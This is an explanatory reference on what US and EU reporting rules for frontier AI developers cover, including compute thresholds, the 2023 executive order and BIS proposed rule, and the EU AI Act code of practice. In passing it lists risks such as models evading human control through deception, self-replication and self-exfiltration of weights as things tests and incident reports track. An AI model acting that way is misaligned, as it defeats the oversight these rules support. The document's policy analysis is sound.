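# What mandatory compute and capability reporting covers and omits for frontier AI developers

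## What a reporting duty asks for, and what training compute measures

Compute and capability reporting is a form of AI regulation that requires companies training very large AI models to give a public body information about those models. These companies, called frontier developers, are the few that build the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Compute here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are on the order of 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). Capability means what the finished model can do. Developers measure it with tests called capability evaluations, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology.

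Many of these duties apply only above a threshold of training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the EU, US and UK instruments and found that none of the three covers inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. This omission matters little if training determines nearly all of a model's risk, because the compute figure and test results then give a regulator most of what it needs. But if the risk depends heavily on who uses the model, with which tools and under how much supervision, a regulator could have every required report and still miss it.

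### Five questions

A reporting duty has five parts: who must report, what fact brings them under the duty, what the report must contain, when it is due and who receives it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division for systems that collect accident reports, asking lawmakers to specify the events, the information, the reporting entities and the recipients. Timing is a separate part here because a developer can know some facts about a model before training begins and others only after months of use.

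The trigger is the fact that brings a developer under the duty, and the report content is the information the developer must then hand over. People often confuse the two, but they can be entirely different. For example, United States workplace safety rules, which Bommasani and colleagues cite for another purpose, partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping logs of work-related injuries. The trigger in this case is the number of employees, while the content is information about injuries.

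An AI law can likewise separate what triggers a duty from what the duty requires. A legislature could require only a safety plan from every developer above 10^26 FLOP, in which case the government would know that a company had crossed the threshold but not by how much. It could also use compute to select developers and then require monthly figures on how customers use the model. The common complaint that compute thresholds ignore deployment (the use of a model by customers or by the developer's own staff) is therefore true of the trigger, but whether it is true of the required content depends on the law.

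### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Text enters the model in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. This is the forward pass, and it yields a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much, so four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives the standard approximation:

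C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, if the model is large relative to the length of text it processes at once.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

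6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one, so the model would bring its developer under the EU rules but not the American ones.

The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half the peak speed the Commission assumes for them (989 trillion operations a second), the example run would take about 84 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the Commission's research service, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would give a regulator a reason to investigate. The Commission lets developers choose one method and tolerates an error of 30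 per cent, which would not move the example run across either threshold.

### The same model in use

Answering a user's question needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 × P operations, or 8 × 10^11 for the 400-billion-parameter model. If customers use one trillion tokens a day, serving them takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP daily, and after 45 days the developer has used as much compute to run the model as to train it. Because the parameter count cancels out, serving overtakes training once a dense model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. After a year, serving has used about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the training figure.

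None of this changes the model's training compute, which determines whether the law applies. That figure is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP whether hundreds of millions of people use the model every day or the developer stores the weights after training and never runs the model again.

The trillion tokens a day is an assumption, and there is little public evidence on the real balance between training and inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of roughly one unit of training compute to four of inference. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 40 per cent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release and 60 per cent into everything else, including research experiments, and that the split shifts to 30 and 70 in 2027. The first figure is second-hand and the second is a modelling input, so both are weak evidence,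 but both suggest that training models for release takes less than half of compute.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Adding serving compute to the reporting threshold would help account for scale, but it would not help much to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, because a trillion tokens of homework help take the same number of operations as a trillion tokens of automated probing of other people's networks.

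### Why lawmakers chose compute

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by when someone can first determine the quantity, how easy it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Training compute does very well on timing because developers budget for it in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company would know one to three weeks before its main training run that the model will exceed a given threshold. A duty that has to apply before training can hardly use any other measure, because test results require a model to test and user numbers are known only once people use the model.

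Training compute is also easier to measure than the alternatives, since a formula with two inputs approximates it. A high threshold exempts almost all developers. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. University groups and small companies cannot afford runs of that size, so a lawmaker who picks such a threshold can truthfully tell them that the law will not apply to them.

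Researchers have found that prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a relationship they call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs have lower error. Training compute therefore allows a reasonable guess at how capable a model will be before the model exists.

Two of the advantages look weaker now than in 2023. Outsiders can in principle check compute figures, because cloud companies can see how much hardware a customer uses. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the regimes it examined rely on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many decide that it does not. The other advantage, that only a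 small number of firms are involved, is also weakening. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months.

These are all reasons to use compute as a trigger, but they don't seem to bear on what a report should contain. A developer cannot describe a model's users before it has any, but it can do so six months later, and a compute trigger doesn't prevent this. The more careful advocates of thresholds accept this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article broadly in favour of them, treats a threshold as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an initial screen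 that takes little effort, if lawmakers use it at all. Erben and colleagues would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

### Where the proxy weakens

At best, training compute predicts average performance across many tasks. Erben and colleagues note that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This limits its usefulness in a safety law, because the dangerous capabilities that worry lawmakers, such as writing a working exploit or troubleshooting a pathogen protocol, are single tasks or narrow clusters of them.

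They also judge that the link between capability and pre-training compute, which is most of what the formula counts, has weakened in recent years. One cause is that developers can have a model reason at the time of use, by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers or by producing many answers and keeping the best. For the example model, a 500-token reply takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first works through a problem for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and the answer may be considerably better, but the training figure doesn't change. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons this way. He offers no measurement for those two numbers, so they are best read as an illustration of the mechanism. Someone also has to pay for the extra computation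 on every query. That makes heavy reasoning expensive for a free chatbot with a vast public, but it is much less of an obstacle for a small group with one valuable target.

Changes after the main training run have a similar effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many cheap post-training enhancements, including better prompting methods, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few as much as a twentyfold increase. The EU's definition counts fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, but the recital behind that definition refers to activities "prior to deployment". A customer who later connects the model to a code interpreter, a long-term memory and a company's internal systems adds little or nothing to the compute total. Ansari argues that in such arrangements the capability lies in the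 surrounding software as much as in the model.

Some dangerous models are trained with far too little compute to reach a reporting threshold. When researchers reversed the objective of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses this example to show that small specialised models can carry serious risks. This gap is unrelated to deployment reporting, and a law would need a separate trigger for biology or chemistry to close it.

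Erben and colleagues have a fair reply to much of this. They argue that a model trained with little compute is still limited in what it can do, and that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save money, so the most capable systems remain among the most expensive to train. This seems to justify using compute to identify the few most capable models. It is much less reassuring about models just below the reporting threshold, and it doesn't address what happens to models above the threshold once people start using them.

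### What goes into the total

The threshold also depends on which operations count, and there is no agreement on that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, sets out its preferences in its *Issue Brief*. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that several of the Forum's exclusions would let developers keep large parts of a project out of the count. The Commission's 2025 rules match the Forum's preferences on some points and are stricter on others.

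| Compute spent on | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | No express rule | Count, unless the teacher is an open model from someone else |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Leave out if people only learn from them | Leave out | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
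| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including samples thrown away | No express rule | Count |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Leave out | No express rule | Leave out, with a written justification |

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the teacher model.

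Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 10 trillion tokens of private text, and its developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. The student's own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the developer must add the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the text, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. If the teacher had generated another half a trillion tokens that the developer discarded, the total would have been 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The difference between these totals is smaller than the permitted 30 per cent error. Casper and colleagues would also count the teacher's training, for a total of about 4.6 × 10^25. The student model is the same in every case, so whether the developer must report depends on how much discarded text the teacher generated and whether the teacher's training counts.

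If several variants of a base model exceed a threshold, one of the Forum's proposals would have the developer report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months. A weaker variant with a hundred times as many users would then appear in a report only if the developer chose to include it.

### Eight facts about use

Test results avoid some of these problems because they measure the model itself rather than the compute used to train it. But they describe one version of the model, under the testers' conditions, usually before most users have access to it. To assess what else a reporting law captures, this reference uses its own list of eight facts about deployment that bear on risk, given below. No statute contains this list, and another author might well divide it differently.

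1. Who has access: vetted testers, paying customers, the general public, or anyone who downloads the weights.
2. Volume of use, in users, requests or tokens.
3. Tools and permissions. A model that can run code, move money or log in to other systems can do damage that a model confined to a chat window cannot.
4. Autonomy, meaning how long the model works without a person approving its steps, and how many copies work at once.
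5. Safeguards in force, such as filters and monitoring, and for which users the developer has switched them off.
6. Internal use by the developer's own staff and systems, which may begin months before release or go on without one.
7. Changes after release, including fine-tuning, new tools and larger reasoning budgets.
8. Incidents and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and happened not to.

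Each AI case ends with a short check against these items. An item counts as covered if the law requires the developer to disclose it. Information that a developer merely has or publishes voluntarily doesn't count.

It would be unreasonable to expect any law to score eight out of eight. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers may not know their models' downstream impact, especially when the weights are open and anyone can run a copy on private hardware. Another kind of market monitoring may be needed to collect that information. They also warn that disclosing detailed usage data could raise privacy problems. The items require totals and descriptions, and none requires a transcript of what a user typed. A company serving a model from its own data centres can get most of this information from records it already needs for billing and security.

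## The 2023 US executive order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies developing the largest models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Training compute determined which developers had to report, and their reports mostly covered training plans, security and test results.

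### What the order required

The order covered companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

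Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. The 400-billion-parameter example model would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens, instead of 15 trillion, to be covered. A 20-billion-parameter biological model would cross the lower threshold after roughly 830 billion tokens. That threshold would probably not have applied to MegaSyn, the drug-discovery model that produced candidate toxins, at any size, because it designs small molecules and does not learn mainly from biological sequences.

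Developers had to give the government information on three subjects:

1. Ongoing and planned activities related to training, developing or producing these models, including the protections around the training process.
2. Who owns and possesses the model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can run), and how the company protects them.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and the measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives.

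The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had in four areas: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The separate cluster duty applied to individuals and organisations whether or not they developed models. It required them to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. The order's interim definition was a set of machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that capacity would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed the European Commission assumes for them. Running at half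 its peak, such a cluster would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 23 days. The duty would therefore have shown the government who had enough computing power to train a reportable model within weeks, even if they had announced no plans to do so.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented computers to train a large model. This is the closest the section comes to requiring reports on who uses a system, but the use it covers is training a model. The cloud provision rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

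### The Defense Production Act basis

The order based its reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The President may require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also runs export controls.

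BIS already surveyed industries under the Act. But the law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that BIS's existing rules had no automatic reporting, so a company had to report only after BIS sent it a survey. BIS first used this existing power, issuing a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September it proposed a rule that would require ongoing reporting.

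Because of this legal basis, BIS had to justify each item by its value to defence. In its proposal, published on 11 September (Federal Register, 2024), BIS argued that manufacturers of military equipment would need advanced models, so the government needed to know how many American companies were building them. It said it needed test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also said it needed to know about dangerous capabilities in case adversaries or terrorists used them. The number of people using a commercial chatbot has little to do with the first three arguments, but it bears on the last because what hostile users can do depends on their access.

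### How the proposed rule would have worked

The proposed rule would have required developers to notify BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January of activities planned for the following six months. An American developer planning to start a 10^26-operation training run on 1 August would therefore have had to email BIS by 15 April. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company knows only one to three weeks ahead that a run will cross a threshold, which suggests that many of these early notices would have been provisional.

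The email would only have to identify the planned activity. BIS would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 calendar days to answer. The developer would have 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer. It would have seven days to respond to a request for clarification, but could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

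The proposal changed the order's triggers for both clusters and models. It narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but widened it by dropping the requirement that the machines sit in a single data centre. The order had counted the computing power used to train a model, whereas the proposal counted a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but did not explain whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the combined total would exceed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

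BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also said that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS meant this to reassure small firms, but it also means the developer reports would at first have covered almost none of the models the public was using.

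### Comments on burden, authority and confidentiality

An agency normally answers public comments when it publishes a final rule. AGORA's tracker entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024, still listed the rule as not finalised, and the order behind it was revoked two months later. The available replies therefore come from the proposal itself and from officials' statements elsewhere.

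Industry complained most about the workload. Two technology trade associations, SIIA (2024) and CCIA (2024), divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours per company, far too low. Both wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), wanted annual reports only. It treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected of any company, but the average would be higher if fewer than 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours.

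None of the three groups offered its own estimate. If BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each company would need about 3,300 hours, or fewer than two full-time employees. That seems tolerable for what BIS called well-resourced technology companies. The groups had a better complaint about clusters that a company had already reported and kept running. The draft left it unclear whether the company had to describe them again every quarter. BIS promised a "simple notification" in the preamble for cases where nothing had changed, but did not spell this out in the text of the rule.

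Supporters thought quarterly reports were too slow. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked that companies disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week. The proposed timetable did allow long delays. If a developer had discovered on 20 April, just after filing, that its model could write working exploits, its next notification would not have been due until 15 July. Even if BIS had sent questions that day, the answers would not have been due until 14 August, almost four months after the discovery.

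Chaudhry also wanted raw test data (including the outliers that companies may discard), profiles of the testers, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips. He wanted companies to describe the deployment environment in which they ran their tests. Of the commenters, he sought the most additional information, but his comment was largely about building and testing, and none of his five recommendations would have required figures on how customers used a model after release.

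Others attacked the rule's legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, called the rule an abuse of a Korean War-era statute and a threat to proprietary information. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Act for wartime procurement. According to the foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), an opponent's account, she cited other uses of the Act in response, such as for semiconductors.

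Other uses of the survey power do not show that this one was lawful, and BIS made a better case in the proposal by quoting the statute. A power to study the industrial base clearly covers a survey of companies whose products the military may need, but it less clearly covers permanent quarterly reporting on safety tests. The Center for AI Policy, in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), supported the rule but still urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly, which would have removed the doubt about BIS's authority.

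The trade groups feared that members of the public could obtain company reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and that hackers could steal them. The proposal largely dealt with public disclosure, because the Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the President determines that secrecy would be contrary to national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also said that responses to a chip survey under the same Act are protected from disclosure under FOIA. The proposal did much less about theft. Companies were to submit notifications by ordinary email, and SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment and then its password to the same inbox gives an intruder both. SIIA suggested a secure portal instead, which would have been an easy change.

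Some commenters also objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asked for a trigger based on performance instead. That would have changed which developers had to report, but not what they had to report about customers.

### What Commerce collected before the order ended

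When BIS was preparing the January 2024 survey, Raimondo said it would require companies to report "every time they train a new large language model" and to share safety data, as quoted in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. By September, BIS had initial responses from major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had submitted red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and details of their large clusters.

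That list closely follows the order and includes nothing about use. But it comes from a press release, and the responses are confidential, so it remains possible that BIS asked some companies about their customers.

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so the proposed rule lost its mandate before Commerce had finalised it. Commerce's power to survey industry did not depend on the order. In August 2025 BIS asked to extend the general survey programme it had intended to use for the AI reports (Federal Register, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, 2025). BIS estimated that the programme would involve 28,000 respondents and take 308,000 hours a year. The AI reports would have taken 5,000 hours, equivalent to less than 2 per cent of that total.

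Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the next presidential order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, as expanding voluntary national security oversight without licensing. The order encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline (Defense One, 2026). Officials with access can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results, but those 30 days fall before the public has used the model.

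### Would the reports have shown how people used a model?

None of the order's three subjects covers how many people use a model. In its complaint about burden, the Chamber listed "the business teams that are responsible for forecasting future customer compute needs" among the staff who would have to contribute, which suggests that companies would have had relevant figures. Under the rule, those teams would have helped describe planned clusters, but the listed topics did not require them to report their forecasts of customer demand.

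Cluster reports would have given only a rough ceiling on use. At half its theoretical peak, a 10^20 cluster could process about 5.4 trillion tokens a day with the 400-billion-parameter model. The trillion tokens a day assumed earlier would take up less than a fifth of that capacity, and the report would be the same whether the company used the rest to train a new model, used it to serve customers or left it idle. A company can also serve customers from many smaller sites, because answering separate queries does not require one large, tightly connected cluster. Some of the computers most heavily used to serve the public might never have appeared in a report.

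The order mentions tools only in the red-team item. A company would have had to report a test in which its model used software to influence events, but not that it had since given a million customers a version with access to their email and bank accounts. The weights item comes closer to covering how a model is used, since a developer that had published its weights would almost certainly have revealed this when describing who possessed them. For a model that customers used through the developer's own servers, the same item would have shown little more than that the developer held the weights.

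Internal use is harder to judge. Using a finished model to write code for its successor is arguably an activity "related to training, developing, or producing" a dual-use foundation model, and a cautious lawyer might have disclosed it. But the surrounding text is about protecting the training process, and a company could reasonably have described its training plans without mentioning which of its own models had helped. Even the broader reading doesn't cover internal use for other purposes, such as running the company's servers.

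### Whether follow-up questions could have filled the gap

Under the proposed rule, questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. The fourth is other information on safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that concern national security. BIS's preamble presents this topic as part of the executive order's own list, but the order lists only three. The fourth topic is worded broadly enough to cover who uses a model and with what tools, and BIS gave limiting misuse by foreign adversaries as a purpose of the rule. A company would have had to answer a question about its users within 30 days.

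Some evidence also suggests that BIS was willing to go beyond the order's wording. SIIA's letter implies that the January survey included questions on general performance benchmarks, pausing development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. These questions still concern testing and safety policy, but SIIA itself asked for room to explain that developers often build safeguards into the application around a model as well as the model itself, which is information about deployment.

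BIS could have asked for the missing facts in follow-up questions, but the rule tied those questions to a notification. A company had to send one only if it was training above the threshold, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A company that finished a model and then sold it for two years without any such activity would have sent seven emails confirming that it had nothing to report, while its number of users might have grown every month. The leading developers rarely stop training, so BIS would probably have had a chance to question them almost every quarter. The gap would matter more for a company that had stopped training frontier models but still served an older one to many users. BIS could have sent that company a separate survey under its general powers, without any help from the quarterly system.

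The seven-day questions would not have helped much either, because they could only clarify answers a company had already given. To ask about a new subject, BIS had to think of it first and add it to the main questionnaire. That is feasible for user numbers, which every developer has, but much less so for a near miss inside a company, because outsiders have no reason to ask until they know that something happened. BIS would also have faced resistance, since SIIA wanted it to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defence.

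Commerce could have fixed most of these gaps without changing the 10^26 reporting threshold. It could have added model use to every questionnaire's required topics and continued sending questionnaires for as long as a reported model remained in service. To cover near misses, the rule would have needed a separate duty to report them promptly, similar to Chaudhry's one-week deadline.

The check below covers the order and the proposed rule together. It counts only what their listed topics required developers to report without BIS asking a further question.

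| Fact about use | Covered? | What a developer had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Partly | Who owns and possesses the weights, but not who the customers are |
| Volume of use | No | Nothing on users, requests or tokens |
| Tools and permissions | No | Test results involving tools, but not the tools customers have |
| Autonomy | No | Tests for self-replication, but not how long models work unsupervised |
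| Safeguards in force | Partly | Measures taken to meet safety objectives, but not which users are exempt |
| Internal use | No | Nothing clearly required, though use in building a new model is arguable |
| Changes after release | Partly | Further training, but not new tools or larger reasoning budgets |
| Incidents and near misses | No | Problems found in red-team tests, but not events during use |

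## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop these models and offer them in the EU. The Act itself requires providers to tell the regulator very little about how people use their models. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report a good deal more.

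The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. The heaviest duties apply above 10^25 FLOP, where *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

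### What every provider above the threshold owes

Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must start the process by notifying the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Under Recital 112, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers are expected to know this before training ends. Erben and colleagues estimate that providers know one to three weeks before a run starts, so the notification would be due between a week before the start and a week after.

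The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means a compute estimate. It doesn't have to include information about users. A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the classification stands if the Commission is not convinced.

*Article 53* requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, including the results of their evaluations. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include training compute in floating-point operations, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. But providers prepare this document only "for the purpose of providing it, upon request" to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Without being asked, they must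 give companies building products on the model documentation of its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content.

*Article 55* (reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds the duties specific to systemic risk. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. Paragraph 1(b) requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, marketing or use, but does not require them to file the assessment with anyone.

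Paragraph 1(c) does require providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Incident reporting*, from the vendor Standard Intelligence, paraphrases the definition in Article 3(49), under which a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

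| Information | Legal source | From every provider | From code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, with evidence on compute | Article 52(1) | Sent within two weeks | The same |
| Technical documentation, including compute | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | Kept until requested | The same |
| Evaluations and risk assessment | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | No automatic filing | Sent in a report by the time of release |
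| Serious incidents | Article 55(1)(c) | Sent without undue delay | Sent within 2 to 15 days |

### What the code adds

Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it contains nearly all of the code's provisions on how models are used.

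That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the EU market. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The Act itself requires developers to send much less information about capabilities.

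Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe how the model has been used and how they expect it to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. The code's glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the description must cover use by the company's own staff as well as its customers. Signatories must also describe each version on the market or in use, including differences in safeguards. If a developer gives vetted security researchers a version with fewer filters, the report must describe that version too.

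Measure 7.1 is weak because it sets no level of detail. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that it doesn't specify what information a developer should give about internal deployment. It doesn't specify this for external use either. To describe how its model is used, one signatory could send monthly token counts by type of customer, and another could write only that businesses and consumers use the model as a general assistant and its engineers use it for coding.

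For example, the code lists the number of business users and end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with access to tools, the level of human oversight and the release strategy. Signatories must draw on this list when they identify risks. No measure requires them to submit user numbers, although a report that relied on those numbers would presumably include them.

The AI Office gets some of the more useful detail only on request. Measure 10.1 asks signatories to describe in detail, as far as they know, how the model fits into larger AI systems, and to keep the description for at least ten years. The Office could learn from it that customers have connected a model to payment systems or industrial controls. The Model Report may not show this, because it has to include only a high-level account of the model's "affordances", the code's word for what its tools and surroundings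 allow it to do.

### When a signatory must update its report

Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more inference compute, serious incidents, near misses, and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as giving it a web browser, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. For other causes, it has "a reasonable amount of time". Once it has confirmed an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report.

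These rules address a problem in the American proposal, under which a company could have changed a deployed model's tools without reporting it. But the developer decides whether a change undermines its own justification. If a model's users grew from 10 million to 100 million while the model stayed the same, the developer could reasonably conclude either that the risk of a cyberattack had risen, because more malicious users had access, or that its filters worked equally well at both scales. In the second case it would owe no update.

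A separate rule requires an updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market. The code exempts a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, so the updates can miss gradual growth in use. An older model also drops out of the six-month cycle once better ones replace it, however many people still use it.

Signatories can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, they must send an interim report that gives their reasons for accepting the risks and describes any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the Measure 7.1 description, so the AI Office may not receive that account of use until three weeks after the model's public release.

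### Incident deadlines

The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the first report. These deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
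| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. The developer must then send a further report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution.

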